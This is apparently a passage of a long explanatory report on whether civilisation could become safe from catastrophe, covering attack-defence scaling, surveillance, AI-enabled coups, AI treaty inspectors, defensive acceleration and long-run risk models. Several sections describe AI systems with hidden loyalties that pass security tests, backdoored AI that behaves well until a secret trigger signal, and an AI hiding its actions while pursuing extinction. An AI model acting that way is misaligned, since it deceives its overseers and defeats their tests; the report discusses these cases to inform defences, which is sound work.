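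A defence that stops 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would cut the yearly risk to about 1 per cent, but the risk over a century would again be about 63 per cent.

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk in one year | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 99.999999% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

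The last row is Shulman's figure of one in a million per century. To reach it, the defence could let through only one attempt in 100 million. It is hard to think of any protection against human attackers that works that well. The defence would also have to cover everybody, because a germ released in an unprotected country can spread to a protected one. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay on why civilisations might tend towards extinction, calls survival a weakest-link problem for this reason.

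Keeping the number of holders small would achieve much more. If only ten governments had the means, and each had the same one-in-a-million chance, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent per century even with no defence. The chance may well be higher for governments, since they have rivals to fear and armies to use.

The calculation treats p as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such a weapon is impossible, and otherwise p is twice as high as assumed. With the 99 per cent defence, the risk over a century would then be 43 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Somebody who was 99.9 per cent sure that no such weapon could exist might still have to accept a risk of up to one in 1,000, a thousand times Shulman's figure. Shulman can partly avoid this difficulty, because his figure applies only to a civilisation that has already become safe, and he allows that civilisation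 may never become safe.

The value of p would also change over time. Defenders might learn from failed attempts, and a first disaster would probably persuade governments to act. But Bostrom expects one successful attack to make the idea more familiar and so more attractive to others. Most attacks would also fall far short of destroying civilisation, so p must be much lower for a permanent catastrophe than for a massacre.

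Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and a defence stopped 99.9 per cent of the attempts, about eight would succeed.

Making people less hateful would help less than it seems, because Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everybody, and he treats each step on that scale as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the number needed to destroy it lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale from a million deaths to 8 billion, a factor of two covers about 8 per cent, which fits his estimate.

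### Attack and defence as spending grows

Whether a defence could ever stop nearly all attacks depends partly on how much attackers and defenders spend. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides increase their spending together, the increase often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their simplest example is a search for flaws in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not yet found, since the defender will repair any that it finds. Let N now be the total number of flaws, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender discover. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to end up with

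A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a program with ten. When each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws, because the two will probably have found different ones. When each side finds five, he expects 2.5. At nine each the figure is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero.

An invasion works similarly. A thin defensive line leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate, and if both armies grow, the attacker can at first push more troops through them. Once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole border strongly, the gaps disappear. When Germany invaded in 1940, France had not extended its Maginot Line along the Belgian border. Cost was a significant reason, so France might have defended itself better if both sides had spent twice as much.

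Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, an attack must fail at any point the defender has fully covered. Second, the defender must be able to afford to cover every point. Third, at some lower level of defensive spending, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Fourth, whether the whole attack succeeds must depend on getting through at least one point.

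Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each incoming missile faces one interceptor with a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. On average, one missile gets through if ten arrive, and 100 if 1,000 arrive. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Defence against drone swarms is less clear, because defending drones can hover in place and fight several attackers in turn.

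So neither attackers nor defenders have an automatic advantage. For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe think that tools able to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones would decisively favour defenders. This is good evidence for Shulman's general hope that a rich and capable society can defend itself. But a defender who finds 99 of 100 flaws still leaves one, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. Attackers who design new kinds of weapon also create vulnerabilities that nobody knew they had to cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

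Easier attack does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is easy and worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that break out are large. A bigger advantage makes war likely, but also shorter and cheaper. States that weigh these costs are very different from people who do not mind dying, so the result offers little reassurance about the apocalyptic residual.

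### Mirror bacteria

Some hazards, such as mirror bacteria, might defeat the body's defences even if everyone had a healthy immune system. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and one is very unlikely to evolve, because almost every part would have to switch at once. But chemists could in principle build the parts deliberately, so Nielsen's point about chance and design applies here.

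In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might respond weakly to mirror-image ones. Viruses and other natural enemies that control ordinary bacteria might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The group thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

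Their predictions come from known biology, because nobody could safely test them. If the predictions are right, Shulman's physical barriers would still work to some extent, since heat and filters work regardless of which form a molecule takes. People could shelter behind them but could not enclose every farm and forest. The case also shows a weakness in the urn metaphor, because scientists recognised this danger well before anyone could create it, which gives governments a chance to prevent it.

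### Too many people to kill

People often reply to these dangers that humans are too numerous and too widely spread to wipe out. RAND, an American research organisation, tested that claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three methods, asking only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try.

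The first was nuclear war. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they judged that somebody could probably design a combination of germs that would kill nearly everyone, though the attacker would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

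The team found that climate change caused by carbon dioxide would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But other greenhouse gases are much stronger and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live.

The team thinks none of this could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society had collapsed, when nobody was left to maintain its machines. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause considerable devastation.

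The reply therefore works well for bombs, which destroy one place at a time, but much less well for something that spreads or fills the atmosphere. It also addresses only whether the species would survive, which is a much weaker claim than that civilisation would. If a germ killed 99.99 per cent of people evenly across the world, a city of a million would have 100 people left. They might live for years on what they found in shops and warehouses, but they could not run a power station or a chip factory.

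The greenhouse gas scenario currently requires a large chemical industry, which international monitors would have a fair chance of noticing. Factories that could copy themselves from local materials would produce the same quantity of gas much more cheaply, and production would be easier to spread across many small sites.

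## Central control or dispersed defence

A civilisation could protect itself from cheap weapons in two broad ways. It could stop people from using them, which would require somebody with the power to watch and intervene, or it could spread better protection so widely that attacks did little damage.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom turns to surveillance because censorship, limits on materials and threats of punishment could all fail against a weapon like an easily made nuclear bomb. That leaves preventive policing, his term for a state's ability to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

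Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. He calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The savings from reduced crime might more than pay for it.

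The police would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that after an attack destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a world of 8 billion would have 800,000 innocent prisoners at that ratio.

Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous recipe might spread within hours. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. People would keep more of their privacy, but any government that later turned oppressive would already have the means of total surveillance.

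Policing individuals does not restrain governments, so Bostrom's second remedy is global governance strong enough to prevent wars and arms races. It would also have to deal with countries that refused to monitor their citizens, since one such country could endanger the rest. History gives little reason to expect quick agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

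Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of these remedies outweigh their dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to stabilise civilisation would require. He also recognises that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, there might be no independent country left to show that people could live differently.

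### The dominant institution

The dominant institution in Forethought's paper is the extreme case of central control. The paper assumes that it is already in power, can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it wants, and is determined to keep its position.

Loyal AI systems would do every job the institution needed, from commanding the army to generating electricity. Its opponents could not hurt it by refusing to work, so they would have to attack it. But the institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there were people or disloyal AI systems, and could assign one to watch each of them. A serious attack would probably take many steps, and the watchers would have a chance to notice each one. If they made a mistake and the institution survived, it could change its methods to make the same mistake less likely.

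The paper argues that this surveillance would eventually be cheap. In 2022, renting eight computer chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, renting them all year would cost $87,600, and doing so for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual economic output.

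However, the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. It would have to fall about 626-fold to bring the cost down to Bostrom's $140 per person, which would take about 11 years at the fastest rate and 36 at the slowest. Forethought warns that current chips are approaching physical limits, though AI could speed up research and make the world much richer. The institution could save money by using simpler programs for most of the watching, as in Bostrom's scheme.

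Cheap watchers might still fail to recognise the purpose of a plan carried out by a much more capable AI system. The institution would therefore have to keep its own AI among the most advanced, or forbid anyone to build a better one.

Forethought thinks a dominant institution might only need to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from settling parts of space it did not govern. People could perhaps still vote to change its policies, even if they could not overthrow it. So the institution need not be a tyranny, though nothing in the argument rules out tyranny.

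The paper's main doubt is that a hack could do worldwide damage in a centralised world, and this is hard to rule out. The institution could run its army, power stations and police on different software, so that one flaw would not expose them all. But it would still need a way to command them all, which an attacker could target.

### Taking over the centre

An attacker who takes over a central authority also gains its weapons, its records and the machines that obey it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, might seize a country this way. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

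Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Soldiers' refusal to help has stopped many coups. An army of robots trained to obey the head of state would remove that obstacle. Making AI more reliably obedient could therefore make a coup easier, unless its designers also settled whose orders it should refuse.

AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. If the army bought robots based on those systems, the robots could pass the army's security tests and still obey him during a coup. Davidson and colleagues noted that in 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, but they expect it to become much easier once AI does most AI research and few humans see how companies make new systems.

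A leader could also gain an advantage by keeping the most powerful AI for himself. He might justify this as a security measure, then use the AI to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military robots that others had built. He would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Putting all advanced AI development into one national project would make each of these dangers worse. Outsiders would know too little to inspect the project's work properly, and the army would have no other supplier. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project might protect AI better from foreign spies and reduce the pressure to race, but they advise against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

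They would buy military AI from several independent suppliers and divide command of it among several people. AI systems would refuse to help with coups, and outside inspectors would look for hidden loyalties. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but the rest could still stop the many people who would seize power only if it were easy.

Suppose central control cut the risk of a catastrophic attack from 10 per cent per century to 0.1 per cent, but added a 1 per cent risk that somebody would capture the centre and impose a permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall to about 1.1 per cent, which is still about 11,000 times the one-in-a-million figure that Shulman proposed for a mature civilisation. If the risk of capture were above 10 per cent, central control would do more harm than good.

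### AI guards and enforced treaties

Shulman expected aligned AI to block attacks and AI police to enforce treaties. Neither necessarily requires a world government. Many people and countries could each have their own AI guards, and rival states could agree to a weapons ban and let AI inspectors enforce it.

An AI inspector is attractive because its understanding of the treaty need not change, whereas a new government can reinterpret an earlier one's promises. Forethought suggests keeping a copy of the original AI and restarting it whenever a difficult case arises, such as a weapon that nobody had imagined when the treaty began. The restarted copy would have had no experiences since then that could alter its goals. It would need to learn only enough about the new weapon to judge whether the treaty covered it.

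Engineers could test the inspector in thousands of simulated crises before trusting it. But an AI could behave well in every test and then misbehave when it received a signal that the testers could not produce. The signal might be the factors of an enormous number, which are practically impossible to calculate but easy to check. Forethought suggests supervising the AI whenever such an unprecedented signal appears, and examining its internal workings for hidden aims. The paper suggests that people could probably solve the alignment problem with enough time and effort, but acknowledges that nobody had done so when it was published in 2023.

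Secret loyalties would be an especially serious problem for a treaty, because other countries would worry that the inspector secretly served the one that built it. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This suggests that countries should insist on seeing the records of how an inspector was made. The country that built it may be reluctant to share them, though, because they could also help a rival build powerful AI.

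Countries could instead use several inspectors, each built by a different country. An attacker would then have to corrupt more than one to hide a violation. But the inspectors might disagree about whether a factory was making medicine or weapons, and somebody would have to decide which one to believe.

Countries also have to agree to a treaty in the first place. AI inspectors could make cheating harder, which would remove one common reason for refusing to sign, but they could not make a country give up weapons it believed it needed. Shulman's expectation that the world will eventually settle into a stable arrangement therefore depends on politics as well as on working inspectors.

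### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wants to make people safer without giving anyone so much control. He set out this idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) restated the idea in *d/acc* as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The idea builds on Bostrom's earlier principle that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

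Buterin wants to develop technologies that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, and that protect people without requiring them to trust a central authority. He applies both criteria to physical safety, disease, computer security and the spread of false information.

He sees the tests as connected. When attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may then rule them permanently. Small and free societies are more likely to survive when defence is easy, as Switzerland has. He argues that central authorities can also be dangerous. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

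To show how dispersed defence might work, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have good ventilation and air filters. Pocket testers detect the new virus after a software update, and hospitals everywhere can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay at home if they are infected. These precautions and the air filters are enough to end the outbreak.

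Such a defence need not be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others. If filters halved this to 2.5, and 60 per cent of people then neither caught nor spread the disease, each infected person would infect only one other on average. With slightly better filters, the outbreak would shrink even if 40 per cent of people ignored the advice, whereas a policing system could fail by missing one attacker.

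A major objection is that few technologies stay purely defensive. An air filter does, but a program that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a hacker. Equipment that makes vaccines from published instructions might also help somebody make a weapon. Even a missile shield can encourage attack, because a country that could stop most incoming missiles would have less to fear from retaliation if it struck first. Engineers therefore cannot judge a technology by its intended purpose alone, and they may discover its offensive uses only after it has spread.

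Defences that are used in many places may also be made in only a few. Solar panels on every roof would keep some power on if the grid failed, but people could not replace them if the few factories that made them closed. A defence fully passes Buterin's second test only if people can make and repair it without depending on one supplier.

Funding is another difficulty. A company can sell an air filter, but it may earn little from checking free software that millions of people use. Buterin proposes that communities pay for such work through funding systems that no single authority controls. In one of his designs, human jurors compare the value of a few projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to many others.

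Some weapons may have no good defence to accelerate. Buterin's filters would do nothing against a nuclear explosion, and Bostrom warns that destruction might keep its advantage even at technological maturity. Dispersed defence could also arrive too late if progress is sudden. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin describes a worst case in which whoever first makes a leap such as nanotechnology quickly finds all the other improvements and takes over everything.

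### Buying time

Buterin was most persuaded by the objection that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before the world had built these defences. His first response is legal liability. Courts could make the users of an AI system pay for the harm it causes, and perhaps its developers and the companies that offer it as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory or data centre would then have a strong reason to improve its security without a government telling it exactly how.

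If liability were not enough, he would consider a way to shut down 90 to 99 per cent of the world's computing power for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them not linked to the military. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the three bodies could not exempt a favoured country's army. Consumer laptops would not need the chip.

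This would be a limited form of central control. A person who captured one of the bodies could stop the machines but could not use them to rule the world. But requiring all three signatures would create a new way for everything to fail. If each body independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of missing its signature in any week, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. A shutdown could be disastrous if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on AI. A grace period would make accidental shutdowns rarer but would also delay deliberate ones.

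Buterin describes both measures as temporary. He expects that what runs on a supercomputer will usually run on a laptop about five years later. A pause would therefore help only if people used the time to build defences that would still work afterwards.

### A head start of a few months

Restricted release is a milder way to buy time. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving powerful hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems. Several people would supervise the work so that nobody could secretly keep a flaw to exploit later. By 2026, AI companies had begun restricting access in a similar way. That April, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to the public.

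The defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers get an equally good tool. That tool may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take such a model back or see what people do with it, and skilled users can remove its safeguards. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months. These estimates cover general ability, so the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. A spy who stole a restricted model, or a state that built its own, would not have to wait for an open one.

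The difference between three months and eight could matter a lot. Suppose engineers need two months to find and repair a set of flaws, and then half of the computers still vulnerable install the repair each month. The table shows how many would still be exposed when attackers caught up.

| Length of the head start | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 6% |
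| 8 months | 1.6% |

Some machines would remain exposed much longer because their owners do not install updates or their makers no longer provide them. Faster repair would help as much as a longer head start. If engineers needed one month for repairs instead of two, a three-month head start would protect as many computers as a four-month head start does in the table.

Defenders could get a new head start each time a better restricted model appeared. A lag of a few months might then protect software for many years, because defenders would repair the flaws each new tool could find before attackers got it. This would work only if the companies stayed ahead, the defenders kept up with the repairs, and the companies chose the defenders well. A list of large firms, for example, could leave out the volunteers who maintain a small program that all those firms use.

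A head start of a few months would help much less against disease. Engineers can send a software fix round the world in a day, but builders may need years to install good air filters in every school and office, so the filters would have to be in place before the dangerous capability appeared. A head start could help researchers design a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and doctors would still have to give it to people.

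Restricted release also creates some of the danger that Davidson and colleagues associate with exclusive access. For a few months, a small number of companies and their chosen partners have hacking tools that nobody else can match. Sharing the tools with more defenders would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would give attackers more chances to steal them.

These approaches can be combined, though each brings dangers of its own:

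| Approach | Hazards it reduces | Hazards it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing and global governance | Attacks by individuals; wars and arms races | Wrongful imprisonment; capture of a world government |
| Dominant institution | Attacks by any weaker rival | Permanent tyranny; a hack that disables everything |
| AI inspectors enforcing a treaty | Secret weapons programmes | Secret loyalties; permanent enforcement of a bad rule |
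| Defensive acceleration | Pandemics and hacking; dependence on a central authority | Wider access to tools that also help attackers |
| Chips that need weekly signatures | Dangerous AI development during a crisis | Accidental shutdown of AI that people rely on |
| Restricted release | Attacks on software during the head start | Exclusive access to powerful hacking tools |

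## Models and forecasts of risk over centuries

Central control and dispersed defence would each lower some risks and raise others, so their value depends on how low the total risk becomes. David Thorstad has calculated that a civilisation gains only modestly from becoming safer unless the risk eventually falls almost to zero and stays there.

### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad's simplest model, in *High risk, low reward*, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

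v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Surviving this century is worth v/r, because it secures the century itself, worth v, and a chance of those that follow. The cut raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

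If the risk is 20 per cent, for example, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the expected future.

This is a problem for people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might reconcile these beliefs. If each century is worth more than the last, because populations grow or lives improve, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but mostly when the risk is low. When value grows with the square of time, cutting the risk by one tenth is worth 4.5v at a 20 per cent risk and 49,950v at a 0.2 per cent risk.

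He also considered a case in which people cut the risk in every future century at once. Starting from 20 per cent, even a 90 per cent cut would leave a risk of 2 per cent per century. Civilisation would still be far from invulnerable, surviving for about 50 centuries on average, so the cut would add only 45v.

### A short period of danger

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's version of the time of perils, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. If the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one tenth is worth about 160v. This is roughly the 2 percentage points that the cut adds to the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the 80 per cent chance of surviving the next one and by the value of the safe period, which is nearly 10,000v.

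The table shows the value of the same cut under other assumptions. The last row uses Shulman's figure of one in a million in Thorstad's formula.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 2,700v | 0.5v |

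The dangerous period has to be short because few civilisations would survive a long one. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

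The later risk also has to be extremely low, and it would be if the invulnerability claim were true. The table shows how much would be at stake if the risk fell, but it gives no evidence that the risk will fall, so someone who doubts that it will can still accept every number in the table.

Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, if a billion people could otherwise live on Earth for a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replied that this reduction sounds small but applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million.

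If the risk stayed constant at Shulman's figure of one in a million per century, a civilisation would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. For AI police to enforce a treaty for billions of years, as he imagines, the risk would have to keep falling, to well below his estimate.

Thorstad also shows that one defence may achieve little while other dangers remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. Assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years, they put the cost in one estimate at $18 to $50 per year of human life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because other catastrophes would kill most of the people saved or prevent them from being born. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the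 original estimate hardly changes.

### Will the risk fall?

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect a large fall in risk. The first is Sagan's hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord develops it by comparing humanity to a young person who may acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad grants that some of this may happen but doubts that it would be enough. If a country with a twentieth of the world's population began to care equally about everyone, it would consider the safety of at most 20 times as many people. But reducing risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent requires a 2,000-fold fall, and reaching Shulman's figure requires a 200,000-fold fall.

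The second reason comes from economics. Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a similar curve for existential risk. In his model, consumption raises the risk and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers from making consumer goods into safety. If safety work is effective enough, the risk falls exponentially towards zero.

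Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, most people who think the risk is high blame new technology, such as engineered germs and advanced AI, which a society could develop without consuming much more. Second, safety research can create dangers, as asteroid deflection does. Aschenbrenner's proofs do not cover a world in which the same discoveries increase both safety and danger.

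The other objection is that the model assumes a society divides its resources in the best possible way, which real societies may not do. A country pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Politicians who face an election in two years also have little reason to protect people who will live 200 years from now.

The third reason is space settlement. Thorstad shows that several routes to safety are weak, but he largely leaves out the one that matters most to Shulman, which is that aligned AI and AI-enforced treaties could end the time of perils. He thinks AI raises too many separate questions for one paper.

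### How sure would a sceptic have to be?

In reply to the mathematical argument, Shulman says that nobody knows whether the risk will fall, so a calculation should include both possibilities. He draws on the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the risk per century stays at 20 per cent and a 50 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The average risk is about 10 per cent, and a civilisation that faced 10 per cent every century would have a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries. But the chance in this example is about 50 per cent, because the civilisation would almost certainly survive if the risk were one in a million and almost certainly end early if it were 20 per cent.

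A sceptic would therefore have to be very confident that civilisation won't reach Shulman's safe state to conclude that its expected future is short. In the table's most favourable case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that state would still make this century's cut in risk worth about 16v. The chance would have to be roughly 1 in 16,000 for the value to fall to about that of one century.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes this reasoning much further. It accepts that doubts about reaching safety might make reducing the risk 100 times less valuable, but argues that the value would still be enormous. If there is a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48, and dividing that by 100 makes little practical difference.

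These replies are a strong defence of the value of reducing risk, but much weaker evidence for invulnerability. Someone who gives the safe state a 1 per cent chance should think the future extremely valuable, but should also think that civilisation will probably never become invulnerable. Shulman puts the chance above 50 per cent, but he bases that number on his seven reasons, not on the mathematics.

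The political scientist Matthew Rendall has replied to Thorstad twice. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Rendall also questions whether the present risk is as high as in Thorstad's examples. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. Ng's upper figure of 0.01 per cent a year is about 1 per cent per century. That would make the near future much safer, but the risk would still be 10,000 times that in Shulman's mature civilisation.

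### Moving to other planets

Settlements on several planets would protect people best against natural disasters. Large asteroids are extremely unlikely to hit two planets in the same century, and a supervolcano on Earth would not affect Mars. But Ord puts existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000 from natural hazards and 1 in 6 from all sources. If he is right, eliminating every natural hazard would remove less than a thousandth of the total risk.

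Distance would also help against some disasters that people cause, such as climate change and nuclear winter, which affect only Earth's atmosphere. Even a settlement that was not fully self-sufficient could be useful if it could last a few years without deliveries and then send people back to Earth.

Thorstad thinks settling other planets would help much less against engineered germs and hostile AI. A few Martian colonists would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth, and people who could spread a germ to every country might well get it onto a spacecraft. He accepts that settlements around different stars would have years to prepare for a threat from their neighbours. But such settlements probably won't exist for thousands of years, which is too late to end the time of perils soon.

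Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He argues that great distances make war difficult and pointless, as they once did between Europe and the Americas. He suspects that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have hardly anything to do with each other. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects the opposite, and compares the future Solar System to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that a bomb matters less if it takes years to arrive and the target can see it coming.

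Information travels much faster than a bomb, and Ord expects a hostile AI that affects one planet to affect them all, since it could spread by radio. Rendall points out that somebody has to receive the signal. Some groups would probably leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and might cut off contact to protect themselves. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of isolating themselves, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 89 per cent.

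But an AI could also send a machine to Pluto. One commenter on the post noted that a spacecraft can already get there in about ten years, and that sending a weapon is far easier than sending a colony. Rendall doubts that an AI would bother hunting down a few hermits. The commenter replied that the same doubt applies to remote islanders on Earth. If an AI would kill them because it wanted every available resource, it would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

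Rendall also imagines settlements that give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. This could happen on a planet much like the Earth. On Mars, people who could no longer make airtight buildings and oxygen equipment would die. Space settlements therefore depend on technology much more than towns on Earth do, and would find it harder to recover from a collapse of their own.

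### More settlements, more attackers

Another commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argued that spreading out could make extinction more likely. If some weapon could destroy every settlement, such as self-copying machines that travel from star to star, only one settlement would have to build it, and more settlements would mean more chances of that happening. Light would also take so long to travel between them that no central authority could police them all.

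The backup calculation showed that extra sites help only against independent failures. Here each new site also adds a possible attacker. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out in some period, and a 0.01 per cent chance of launching an attack that destroys everyone.

| Settlements | Chance that nobody survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.10% |
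| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |

With these invented numbers, having four settlements is safest, and having 1,000 is almost as dangerous as having one. The safest number depends on how likely settlements are to attack and whether an attack could reach them all. If a few settlements could defend themselves or hide, the risk would not keep rising in this way as more were added.

Rendall thinks defenders would usually have the advantage over such distances. Another reader disputed the idea of destroying planets with lasers, citing an estimate that a laser is effective only within about one light second against a target that can react. Mars is about three light minutes away even at its closest. A settlement could also build mirrors or spread out over many small habitats. Self-copying machines are harder to dismiss, though the reader saw no reason why hostile ones would do better than machines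 built to stop them.

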